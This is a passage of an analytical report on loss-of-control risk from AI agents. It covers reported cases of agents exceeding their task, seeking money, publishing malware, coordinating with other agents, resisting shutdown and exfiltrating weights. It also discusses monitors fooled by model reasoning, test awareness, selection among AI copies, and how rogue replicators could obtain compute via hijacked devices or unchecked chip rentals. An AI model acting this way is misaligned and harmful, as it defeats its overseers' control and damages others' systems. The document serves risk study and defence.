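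Test awareness may have raised or lowered these figures. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack more freely because it expects nobody to be harmed. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its 32 per cent may overstate what it would do on the real internet. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, but the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had better inclinations or had become better at recognising the test.

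The July incident gives evaluators a good reason not to dismiss misbehaviour by a model that says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said this about a real person. OpenAI has also found such statements in 0.76 per cent of its agents' internal work, where nothing was simulated.

### Money, accounts and the role of training

One of four other incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 was a small case of an agent seeking resources. All four occurred in security exercises whose instructions said that the agent had no internet access, although a configuration error had left it connected. In the resource-seeking case, Mythos 5 tried to register an email account so that it could publish a malicious software package. Registration required a phone number, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. When that failed, it found a free email service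 and stopped looking for money. It then published the package, which 15 outside systems installed.

We would expect this if money is useful for almost any goal, including a modest one. The agent looked for only enough money to buy one phone number, and it stopped looking once it had a cheaper way to get the account.

Training might explain why agents behave like this. If developers reward a model for completing tasks, they may also reinforce whatever reasoning allowed it to complete them, including convenient false conclusions. Järviniemi and colleagues favour this hypothesis but had little information about how the companies trained their models. Anthropic examined its own training records and could not find a single root cause. Biased reasoning did appear during training with rewards, but its rate did not rise as training went on, which suggests the rewards were not directly encouraging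 it. Biased reasoning became less common when the company added exercises designed to teach better conduct.

### Self-preservation and growth

The evidence for overreach is now strong. It comes from several research groups, involves models from more than one company, and includes actions against real targets. Self-preservation is much harder to demonstrate, because an agent must keep running to finish its task and may resist shutdown for that reason alone. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found in 2025 that some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism so that they could complete a simple task. The unfinished task is enough to explain this resistance. A clearer test would tell an agent that its task was done, or that an equally good replacement would finish it, and then check whether it still resisted shutdown.

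None of these studies found an agent with a lasting aim to grow. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. It found no further incidents as severe as the four it already knew about, and in those four it found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task. Two of the agents did not behave like systems seeking to expand. One stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, though it usually continued when researchers reran it from earlier points. Another had tried to abandon its exercise before it broke into outside systems.

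This is reassuring but limited evidence. The search was for agents that had reached the internet, so it would not reveal an aim that no agent had yet been able to act on. The judgement about goals also relies partly on the models' written reasoning, which can be incomplete or misleading. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated.

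An agent without a lasting aim could still overreach indefinitely if its task never ends. The agents in the second Shanghai scenario had to keep a service "continuously available", and in principle they could always add another backup. One agent's gains can also outlast its own run. During the July tests, UK AISI found that an agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts.

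### METR's and Anthropic's assessments

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, found small rogue deployments plausible inside four AI companies, partly because agents had a plausible motive, meaning that they might attempt harmful actions. METR had access to each company's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. It also drew on its own tests, the companies' published and private information, and an exercise in which a red team probed defences from inside Anthropic. An agent could start a rogue deployment simply because unauthorised copies would help it finish a job, even if it had no wish to survive or grow.

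The assessment covered the four weeks to 16 March 2026, before Mythos 5 was in use. One of the four incidents at Anthropic happened in January, but the company did not discover it until August, so it could not have informed METR's conclusion.

METR discloses the compromises it made to get access. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information. Companies could also remove non-public details, and METR flagged only the removals it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the overall assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement about what was relevant.

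Developers also assess their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and undetected. It rates the expected harm from known misalignment as low. It lists reasons it might be wrong, including that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they are scaled up. Part of the argument depends on what the models cannot yet do in secret, so Anthropic will have to justify that part again for each more capable model.

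## Growth without goals: natural selection among copies

A population of machines could grow even if no machine in it had that goal. If copies differ slightly, pass on their differences and spread at different rates, the fastest-spreading variants will gradually come to make up the population. Biologists call this natural selection. It requires no planning and occurs even in bacteria.

### Three conditions

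The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out the requirements in 1970. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, states them as follows:

1. **Variation:** individuals differ in their characteristics.
2. **Retention:** later versions of individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. **Differential fitness:** different variants spread at different rates.

Lewontin's own wording of the second condition is stricter because it requires fitness itself to be heritable, as the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). A copy that spreads quickly must therefore pass on whatever makes it spread quickly. If it did so only because it landed on a good computer, its copies elsewhere will have no advantage.

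Suppose that 1 per cent of an agent's copies carry a small change, perhaps a habit of retrying failed transfers once more. Their number grows by 12 per cent a day, while the rest grow by 10 per cent. After t days the variant's share of the population is given by

share ÷ (1 − share) = (1/99) × (1.12/1.10)^t

The variant makes up about 6 per cent of copies after 100 days, half after 255 days and 88 per cent after a year. No population could keep growing by 10 per cent a day, which would multiply it about a quadrillion-fold in a year. But the formula depends only on the ratio of the two growth rates, so the shares are the same if a shortage of computers holds the total steady and affects both kinds equally.

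If every copy is an exact descendant of one original, there are no variants, so the mix of copies doesn't change. If two versions exist at the start, the faster one takes over even when copying is exact, but then the change stops. Copying speed also stops determining the mix if people decide which copies run. A company that always runs 99 standard copies for each variant keeps the variant at 1 per cent. It could also make the variant decline by shutting down 2 per cent of the variant's copies each day, provided it can tell the two kinds apart.

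Selection may not require copying. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) uses simulations to argue that selection can also act through persistence. On this view, a company that switches off the agents that are easiest to switch off will be left with the hardest ones, even if no agent ever copied itself.

### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that the AI industry will produce this kind of selection without anyone intending it:

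1. AI development will meet the three conditions. There will be many different AIs, new ones will resemble old ones, and some will spread more than others.
2. Competition between companies and between armed forces will weaken people's control over which AIs spread.
3. Natural selection usually leads to selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps something spread at the expense of others, with or without any intent.
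4. It produces altruism only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or where favours are returned, and these are unlikely to protect people from AIs far more capable than they are.
5. The most influential AIs will therefore tend to be selfish, and people could lose control of them.

In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options, so it tends to do better, and competitive pressure spreads it. In another, one AI is easy to deactivate and a second is so integrated into daily operations that switching it off would be disruptive. The second lasts longer, whether or not it wants to survive. Hendrycks accepts that being useful also helps an AI spread, but merely appearing useful does too, and users cannot always tell the difference.

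Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) argued that such an extreme conclusion needed a formal model. Some now exist, including one in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026). In that model, behaviour that benefits people slows an AI's reproduction in the short run but increases people's capacity to support AI systems, so a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour can grow faster in the long run than either alone.

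A simple example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose good and bad years alternate. A purely selfish lineage doubles in good years and shrinks to a tenth of its size in bad ones, so every two years it shrinks to a fifth. A lineage that also helps people grows by only half in good years but, with their support, keeps 80 per cent of its copies in bad ones, so it grows by 20 per cent every two years. Under other conditions, selection in the same model favours no helpful behaviour, so selection does not automatically produce either selfishness or cooperation.

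### Tierra and Avida

Digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves inside a simulated computer, provide a direct test of Hendrycks's third premise. The ecologist Thomas Ray built the best-known system, Tierra, around 1990. He wrote one self-copying program, 80 instructions long, and released it into the computer's memory. Ray set the programs no task. The system introduced random errors, gave each program some processing time and deleted mainly older programs when the memory filled up.

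Parasites soon appeared. They were only 45 instructions long because they had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that hosts that resisted the parasites, hyperparasites that exploited them, and forms that cooperated also evolved. Ray had designed none of them. This supports Hendrycks's claim that exploitation can arise without intent, although cooperation also arose.

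Avida, a later system, gives programs extra processing time for performing logical operations. In an experiment that Richard Lenski and colleagues published in 2003, 23 of 50 populations evolved the most complex of the rewarded operations, which nobody had written into the programs. When the simpler operations that served as steps towards it earned no reward, none of 50 populations evolved it.

AI agents differ from these organisms in ways that should make evolution slower. Ray designed Tierra's instructions so that randomly altered programs would often still work, and he supplied the memory and processing time. Random changes are much more likely to break ordinary code. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), a small language model wrote out the program that would train its offspring. In the first lineage, about a quarter of the offspring contained errors, and every error was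 fatal.

But an agent that can program can also adopt existing code instead of waiting for a lucky error. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares AI systems that do this to bacteria that acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from other lineages. Boudry and Friederich think such borrowing, along with planned redesign, makes AI development less Darwinian, because the lines of descent become tangled. That is a fair point about classification, but borrowed code could still help a replicator spread.

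### Is AI development more like breeding?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think the important question is who controls reproduction. They note that dog breeding also meets the conditions, and that many dogs are meek and obedient because breeders stopped aggressive ones from reproducing. They argue that AI is domesticated too, because people decide which models to develop and release, and that it would "go feral" only if systems copied themselves without supervision. They accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, and then drawing conclusions that hold only for unguided selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) also expects people to decide which lineages grow, at least initially, because they will allocate the compute.

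Domesticated AI could still be dangerous. An army could breed it to be lethal, as some people breed fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich don't think that competition always makes products more dangerous, though. Airlines compete, and flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators insisted on it. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or nuclear reactors, because it has many more uses and its workings are opaque.

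The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels revived the debate in April 2026 with a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without such control. They think AI may be moving from the first towards the second.

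One argument against comparing selection among AIs to breeding is that many different people select among open-weight models. A company may select for docility, while people who modify its model select for virality or the ability to evade filters. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that thousands of medieval farmers also selected crops without a central plan, and the result was still breeding. Because different people want different things, he thinks one selfish type is less likely to win everywhere. This is persuasive against the idea that all AIs will become selfish, but less reassuring about a single harmful type, because no central breeder can exclude it.

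The three also argue that the comparison with farm animals is misleading. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, breeders mostly selected animals for traits that had little to do with control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which could erode control. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. But a chess program deals only with positions on a board, so it is weak evidence about agents that can use computers and spend money.

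The hardest problem for the breeding analogy is that breeders can select only on what they observe. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, warn that tests of outward behaviour will miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, if a model fails once in 10,000 runs, a developer who tests it 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, correctly replies that animal breeders have always selected on what they could observe, but a dangerous cow can do much less damage than an AI system that fails catastrophically.

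Selection can also produce variants that pass a test for the wrong reason. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, once tried to stop his programs from evolving to replicate faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. This selected for programs that stopped replicating when they received the test environment's inputs, then replicated quickly once they were back in the main population.

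Boudry and Friederich object that the argument is circular, because an AI would deceive its breeders only if it were already selfish. Ofria's programs deceived without having motives, so the objection fails for this kind of deception. Boudry also argues that a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on deceiving anyone. But if customers choose models that seem helpful, and developers build on the ones that sell, models that only seem helpful can spread too. There is no evidence that this has made AI models selfish, and developers retrain models when they discover deception.

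### Do today's replicating agents meet the conditions?

The agents in Palisade's experiment copied their weights exactly and passed on the same prompt. The copies could multiply, but there was almost no variation among them for natural selection to act on. Boudry and Friederich make the same point about most computer viruses. Exact copying would also preserve any good behaviour that developers had trained into a model before it escaped.

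Hintze tested several other ways in which a language model might pass on its traits:

| What the copy inherits | Source of differences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A program that trains it from scratch | The parent's errors in writing out the program | Copying improved |
| Weights with random changes | The program that copies them | Populations died out, stopped changing or improved slightly |
| Knowledge taught by the parent | Errors and gaps in the teaching | Much of the knowledge was lost |
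| Weights, plus training text used to adjust them | Changes to the text | Not tested |

The clearest success used tiny models with about 27,000 parameters. Each model wrote out a program, and Hintze's system ran that program to train a new model, which learned to write the program itself. Each of the 100 places in the population received the same compute budget, so models that needed less compute to train had more offspring, and those that copied accurately had more offspring that worked. Although no model had the aim of copying itself better, the share of exact copies among a model's offspring rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent over 16 generations. Two accidental changes accounted for the gain, and all 88 working models in the last generation carried both.

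Selection can also drive replicators extinct. In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by how little they trained, ignoring how many working offspring they produced. A variant that barely trained filled 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring couldn't replicate, and the population died out in the next generation.

When models passed on randomly altered weights, most changes that had any effect broke the copying program. At the highest mutation rate, most of the 100 populations died out, but 12 survived by disabling the line of code that made the changes. Models that copied themselves exactly had no broken offspring, so they replaced the others, and evolution stopped. Hintze concludes that replicators that can copy themselves perfectly may limit their own evolution.

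Teaching each new copy from scratch takes a lot of computing time when the models are larger. Hintze had a model with 0.6 billion parameters teach a newly initialised copy for two to three days on a single chip. The copy could reproduce the replication program almost exactly, but kept only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard benchmarks. Training a population of 100 better-taught copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Hintze thinks the remaining route for capable models is to copy the weights and then adjust them by training on inherited text, which would avoid most of this computation.

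Prompts and notes are easier to change than weights. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), for example, used evolved prompts with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Anthropic's trials on small devices, inherited notes made later copies more successful at a set-up task, so the notes both varied and persisted. But the researchers did not show that copies with better notes left more descendants than copies with worse ones, which natural selection requires.

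The Toronto worm came closer, since it could rewrite its own program and started its own copies on a network where nobody chose which ones survived. But its longest chains lasted only seven generations. If a variant's advantage per generation equalled the daily advantage in the worked example, its share would rise from 1 to about 1.1 per cent over seven generations. A variant that left twice as many copies per generation as its rivals would reach 56 per cent. Selection could therefore matter within a week, but only if some change greatly increased the number of copies a variant left.

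Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the self-copying seen so far is not a product of evolution, but they think it could lead to an ecosystem scenario. They say Palisade's agents performed "unauthorized self-copying", which overstates the evidence, because Palisade's researchers told the agents to replicate and prepared the target machines. Boudry agrees that replicators may one day spread in the wild, and that imperfect attempts to remove them would favour the most resistant. He expects a long arms race like the one against computer viruses, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

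Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need measurable thresholds to distinguish breeding from uncontrolled evolution. They propose assessing the whole system around a model as well as the model. This matters because an agent whose weights never change could still meet all three conditions if it edits its own notes, passes them to its copies and runs where nobody controls which copies survive.

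## What growth needs: computers, money, energy and factories

A population of copies can evolve only while it lasts, and every copy runs on a computer that somebody pays for and can switch off. It makes sense to test the assumptions about supply and persistence together, because whether a replicator takes over many machines or dies out depends on how quickly its copies are removed as well as how quickly it makes new ones.

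### Births and removals

Let N be the number of running copies, b the number of new copies that each one starts per day, and d the rate at which people remove copies. Then

dN/dt = (b − d) × N

and the population grows whenever b is greater than d. If nobody removes any copies, it doubles every 0.693 ÷ b days. Zhou and Freeman think that a replicator on cheap household devices might have "a doubling time of days". If that means five days, b is 0.139 a day. At that birth rate, 1,000 copies would fare as follows:

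| Removal rate per day | Average life of a copy | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 64,000 |
| 0.10 | 10 days | 3,200 |
| 0.139 | 7.2 days | 1,000 |
| 0.20 | 5 days | 160 |
| 0.30 | 3.3 days | 8 |

Defenders have to find the average copy within about a week, before it has replaced itself, though they can take longer to find some copies. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese business press account of the Anthropic trials, the researchers compare this to controlling an epidemic, which dies out once each case causes fewer than one new case on average.

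The time it takes to copy the files has little effect on b. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that each hop in Palisade's chain across four countries took about 50 minutes. If every copy kept up that pace, one copy would become more than 400 million within a day. But Palisade had prepared each target, and a real replicator would have to find its own. *'A Fundamentally New Threat'* (Wright, 2026) reports that the Toronto worm, which searched for targets, took about five days to reach half of a test network with no defences. Half the network was 16 or 17 machines, which takes about four doublings from one machine, so each doubling took about 30 hours.

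The removal rate would also change. Suppose defenders can clean 1,000 machines a day, however many are infected. They would shrink a population of 5,000 copies, which starts about 690 new ones a day, but a population of 10,000 would keep growing, because it starts about 1,390. An unchecked population doubles in five days, so a delay of that length could decide the outcome. But a single software update might protect a whole class of devices at once.

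The birth rate also falls as vulnerable machines run out. If the copies can use only K machines, and a cleaned machine can be taken over again, the population levels off at

K × (1 − d/b)

With a removal rate of 0.10, that is 28 per cent of the vulnerable machines. A clean-up that is nearly fast enough could therefore leave a large permanent population. Repairing machines works better than cleaning them because it reduces K.

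Removing a replicator may also require several countries to cooperate. Palisade's agent moved between machines in different countries as easily as between machines in one region, and Palisade expects the mix of jurisdictions to make a real replicator much harder to shut down.

### What a copy must earn

A population that rents its computers has to satisfy a second condition. If each copy earns e dollars a day, costs c to run, and needs s to set up another copy, then

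b ≤ (e − c) ÷ s

Rents for AI chips vary by provider and by month, but $3 an hour is a round figure for one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that analysts often use as a unit of compute. At that rate, a chip costs $72 a day, or about $26,000 a year. A copy running on one H100 will run out of money if it earns $60 a day, but will have $28 a day to spare if it earns $100. If setting up another copy takes $500 in deposits and failed attempts (an invented figure), that surplus lets the population double about every 12 days. To double every five days, each copy would have to earn about $141 a day. The agents in Bottleneck Labs' trials earned nothing, although later models are better at paid work.

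Competition makes this condition harder to meet. A rogue copy has to sell its work in a market where companies sell similar work from their own agents. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that each GB300 chip in a rack of 72 served 57.5 agents at once, while the older H200 served 1.4. These are Nvidia's own benchmark figures. Newer chips cost more to rent, but surely not 40 times more, so a copy on a single old chip would have much higher costs per job than a company with modern racks.

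More capable agents might not find it easier to pay for the chips they run on. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, relays an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that smarter models will push up chip rents. If an H100 could run the equivalent of a human engineer, it could rent for more than $250,000 a year, or about $685 a day. Legitimate companies would bid for the same chips, so the agents' rent would rise along with their earnings. This seems to me the most neglected part of the economics, because people usually assume that more capable agents will cover their costs more easily.

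Using stolen computers avoids rent, because the owner pays for the chip and the electricity. But the owner of a chip worth $72 a day has a reason to check what it is doing, so theft may lower c but raise d. Computers that their owners never check are the easiest to steal unnoticed.

### Fifteen television boxes

Zhou and Freeman tried running a model on machines of this kind. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for $55 each, $825 in total. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little for the model they chose, Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters. They split the model by hand so that each box computed two layers and passed the result to the next box over a local network. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second.

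华尔街见闻 reports a projection from this demonstration to Kimwolf, a real network of hijacked devices that at its peak had more than 2 million machines, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. Two million devices make about 133,000 groups of 15, so at the measured speed they would produce

2,000,000 ÷ 15 × 0.39 = 52,000 tokens a second

The article puts the output at 80,000 tokens a second, which it equates with 40 H100s. That would require 0.6 tokens a second from each group, 50% faster than in the demonstration, and the article doesn't explain the difference. At the demonstrated speed, the output would equal that of 26 H100s, using the article's rate of 2,000 tokens a second per chip. Either way, 2 million hijacked devices would do the work of a few racks of equipment that anyone could rent for between $1,900 and $2,900 a day, at $3 an hour per chip.

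Even 52,000 is probably too high. The 15 boxes shared one local network, whereas hijacked devices sit in different homes with slower connections between them. Routers also usually have less memory than the boxes did. A group works only when all 15 devices are online, so if each is online 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the group works only 46 per cent of the time. Unplugging one box would hardly affect the network as a whole, as the article says, but it would stop that box's group until another device took over its two layers.

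At full speed, each group would write about 34,000 tokens a day, or roughly 25,000 English words. If installing a new copy required 100,000 tokens of reasoning (an invented figure), it would take three days, which fits a doubling time of days. Such a population could keep spreading, hold on to its devices and complete many small, independent jobs. It could also flood websites with traffic, as ordinary botnets do without AI. It would be far too slow to react while a defender was working on the same machine, or to finish a long software project before a competitor.

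It could not train a serious successor either. Suppose a training run takes 10^25 operations. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at peak, and training might achieve 40 per cent of that, so the run would take one chip about 790 years and 40 chips about 20 years. Scattered TV boxes would do worse, because training has to move much more data between machines than running a finished model does.

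Zhou and Freeman point out that a replicator spread across TV boxes would be hard to shut down because it has no central point to switch off. Still, even a compressed model takes up several gigabytes, and an internet provider might notice a TV box that repeatedly sends and receives that much data.

### The world's supply of AI chips

All of this is tiny next to the compute companies already own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. These would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the other power that servers and data centres use. Forty H100s are one part in 375,000 of the 15 million. An intruder who got hold of one chip in 10,000 would have 1,500 H100-equivalents, about 40 times as much compute as the 2 million devices provide even on the more generous estimate.

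The supply is also growing quickly, though the published growth rates measure different things:

| What Epoch AI measured | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold a year | Since 2024 |
| Total computing power of all AI chips | 3.3-fold a year | Since 2022 |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | One year |

The first figure comes from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, and the second from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The second is higher partly because it includes 2023, when quarterly sales were growing about sixfold a year. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that the evidence is not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations. The third figure comes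 from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Computing power measured in operations per second grew 2.6-fold over the same year, but this measure misses part of the improvement because running agents also depends on memory and communication between chips.

Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, or about 40 every three minutes, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the compute produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

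A population that started on a single chip and doubled every five days would still need all 15 million chips within four months. Long before then, it would have to take chips from people who were using them. There may be little idle capacity to take, since Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. A shortage raises rental prices and gives owners more reason to watch for missing capacity.

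### Rohlf's case against replication at scale

Before any of these experiments, the security specialist Chris Rohlf argued in *AI Replication* (2024) that engineering and economics would stop AI from replicating at scale. He granted that an agent might have reason to copy itself in case its hardware failed, then considered three ways it could get the computers to run those copies.

A self-replicating machine might earn money legally by writing, programming or reporting software flaws for a reward. Rohlf thought this could pay for running copies and even for adjusting a model to a narrow task, since one large reward might cover several months of compute, but probably not for training new models. Crime might bring in enough for that. The average ransomware payment in 2024 was about $5 million. At $3 an hour, the training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $21 million, or roughly four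 such payments, not counting failed experiments. But crime on that scale attracts the police and security researchers. Rohlf admitted that the threat of arrest would not deter software, which weakens law enforcement because it depends heavily on deterrence.

The agent might instead break into other people's machines. Rohlf thought no existing model had the skill, and an agent would struggle to study a remote system closely enough to find a way in. Early internet worms reached more than a tenth of all connected computers within hours, but such outbreaks later became rare because software became harder to attack, owners repaired flaws sooner, machines became less alike, and defenders learned to work together to detect and neutralise worms. Criminals and spies also found it more profitable to use a valuable flaw quietly. Rohlf concluded that autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the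 short to medium term.

The 2026 experiments have made the argument about skill outdated. Palisade's agents and the Toronto worm broke into machines and started copies of themselves there. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox in offline tests, for about $1,000 each. They could not get the same result with Chrome. Differences between machines also offer less protection against a worm that works out a new approach for each one.

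The rest of Rohlf's case has held up better. None of the replication experiments included defenders trying to find and remove the copies, so they measured something about b but almost nothing about d. The experiments also didn't require a replicator to pay for itself. Rohlf expected defenders to use the same AI skills to find and repair flaws first, which would reduce the number of machines a worm could use.

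A related objection is that the most capable models are too large to spread. Watkins, an expert Live Science interviewed, said it was "not currently feasible" for something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself, because of the resources it would require. This is a good objection for models of that size, but not for the small model that copied itself in Palisade's trials. The models that can spread now are small ones, which are also the least able to earn money or outwit people.

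### Could people stop rogue agents from buying compute?

Participants in an online forum debate about rogue agents accepted that the agents might get money but disagreed about whether they could spend it on chips. One argued that the more work the agents did, the easier they would be to detect. This participant thought it might be hard to prevent their crimes but relatively easy to prevent them from paying for compute.

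Another replied that the world contains many untracked chips, including gaming cards, and that many sellers ask for little or no identification. A reader reported renting three machines with eight H100s each the week before without any identity check. Agents could buy through human intermediaries, and if they worked in dozens or hundreds of separate groups, finding one group would not expose the others. Even if the United States and its allies imposed strict rules, some country might keep looser ones.

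The participants disagreed less than this suggests. The one who doubted that a ban would work also expected governments to shut rogue agents out of most of the supply, and expected the agents' position to worsen as controls on new chips tightened. They claimed only that agents of roughly human ability might be difficult to eliminate completely, not that the agents could get 5 per cent of the world's chips, which would be 750,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch's count.

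Both sides can be right, because controls on sales would slow the agents' growth and limit how many chips they could ever hold, but eliminating the agents would also require finding the copies that already have chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, so one government could regulate access to most of it. The remaining 28 per cent of the 15 million H100-equivalents is still more than 4 million.

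Controls would restrict large models most. The debaters considered a future model whose compressed weights take up 5 terabytes, which would need eight to twelve machines with eight H100s each. At $3 an hour per chip, one copy would cost between $4,600 and $6,900 a day. The machines might not need to be in the same building. One participant estimated that an ordinary data-centre connection might be just fast enough to link them, although the chips would be idle most of the time. Somebody would still have to rent or buy 64 to 96 chips for each copy, and suppliers could ask questions about each order.

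### Robots that build robots

Software can spread only across hardware that already exists. An agent can copy its weights in minutes, and it can take over a machine or steal money almost at once, but theft only changes who uses the existing chips. Making more chips requires factories, and the mines and power stations that supply them.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought describe three stages in which AI could expand this physical base. First, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and factories run by AI build more robots and factories. Hadshar and Davidson think this system could double about once a year with present-day physical technology, provided AI can do all the thinking. Eventually, very small machines might copy themselves in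 days or weeks, as some living things do.

The population equation also works for robots. Suppose that making one robot, along with its share of the mines, power stations and factories behind it, takes 4,000 hours of robot labour, and that each robot works 20 hours a day. A robot can then make another in 200 days, so b is 0.005 and the population doubles every 139 days. If robots last four years on average, the doubling time rises to 161 days, and if half of them also make goods for people instead of building robots, it rises to just over a year. These numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the 4,000 hours, which nobody can measure until robots can do the whole job.

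| What doubles | Time to double | What it needs for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Copies, if prepared machines were always available | About 50 minutes | Twice as many machines |
| Copies on household devices | Days | Twice as many vulnerable devices |
| The world's AI computing power | 7 months | Chips, power and money from the wider economy |
| Robot factories | About a year | Twice as much of nearly everything |
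| Very small replicating machines | Days or weeks | Inventions that nobody has made |

AI computing power already doubles faster than Hadshar and Davidson's robot factories would, because the AI industry is still a small part of the economy and can draw money, power and materials from the rest. A robot economy that doubled every year would have to double its mines and power stations too. If the 10 gigawatts that Epoch's chips would draw doubled every year for a decade, with no gain in efficiency, the total would reach about 10,000 gigawatts, roughly three times the world's current average electricity generation.

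Chip plants also limit growth, because they take years to build and depend on specialised equipment from very few suppliers. Li and Bye treat high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor in an AI chip, as the current bottleneck in production. Robots that could make their own arms and motors but not this memory could multiply no faster than the memory supply grew, unless they learned to use less of it in each machine.

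The lunar factory shows how quickly such a dependence can grow. The NASA group planned for it to copy itself in about a year, and each copy would need perhaps 4 to 10 tons of parts from Earth, so the deliveries would double each year along with the number of factories. Ten annual doublings turn one factory into 1,024. The tenth doubling alone adds 512 factories, and rockets would have to deliver about 2,000 to 5,100 tons of parts that year.

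Physical growth is also much easier to stop than the spread of software. A copy on somebody's TV box may go unnoticed for months, but a power station or a chip plant takes up land, needs permits and suppliers, and cannot move. It would therefore be very hard for machines to build an industrial base against people's wishes unless they already had enough power to defend it. More plausibly, companies and governments would build the robot factories themselves, because they want what the factories produce, and then become too dependent on them to turn them off.

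## How the literature on loss of control uses the scenario

Few writers on loss of control rely on all six assumptions. The literature contains at least five different scenarios, and an objection that refutes one may not apply to the others.

### Escape, and staying put

In the first story, an agent escapes the servers where its developer runs it, finds computers and money elsewhere, and copies itself until nobody can shut down every copy. METR described this in 2024 as the rogue replication threat model. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) call it the "power-seeking agent" in *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control. They think it requires abilities that current systems have not fully demonstrated, although the gap is narrowing quickly.

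The scenario also needs a reason for the agent to leave. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took opportunities to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at replication in its own tests, although the success rate when it asked for replication rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. A particular threat can apparently trigger an escape attempt, but there is little sign that models have a persistent goal of leaving.

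An agent that escapes without its weights must also send every query to a company that runs a suitable model. Bollinger and colleagues point out that only a few cloud providers worldwide run the most capable models, and they consider traffic to these providers the most reliable place to look for a runaway agent. A small open-weight model running on its own chip would avoid that check entirely.

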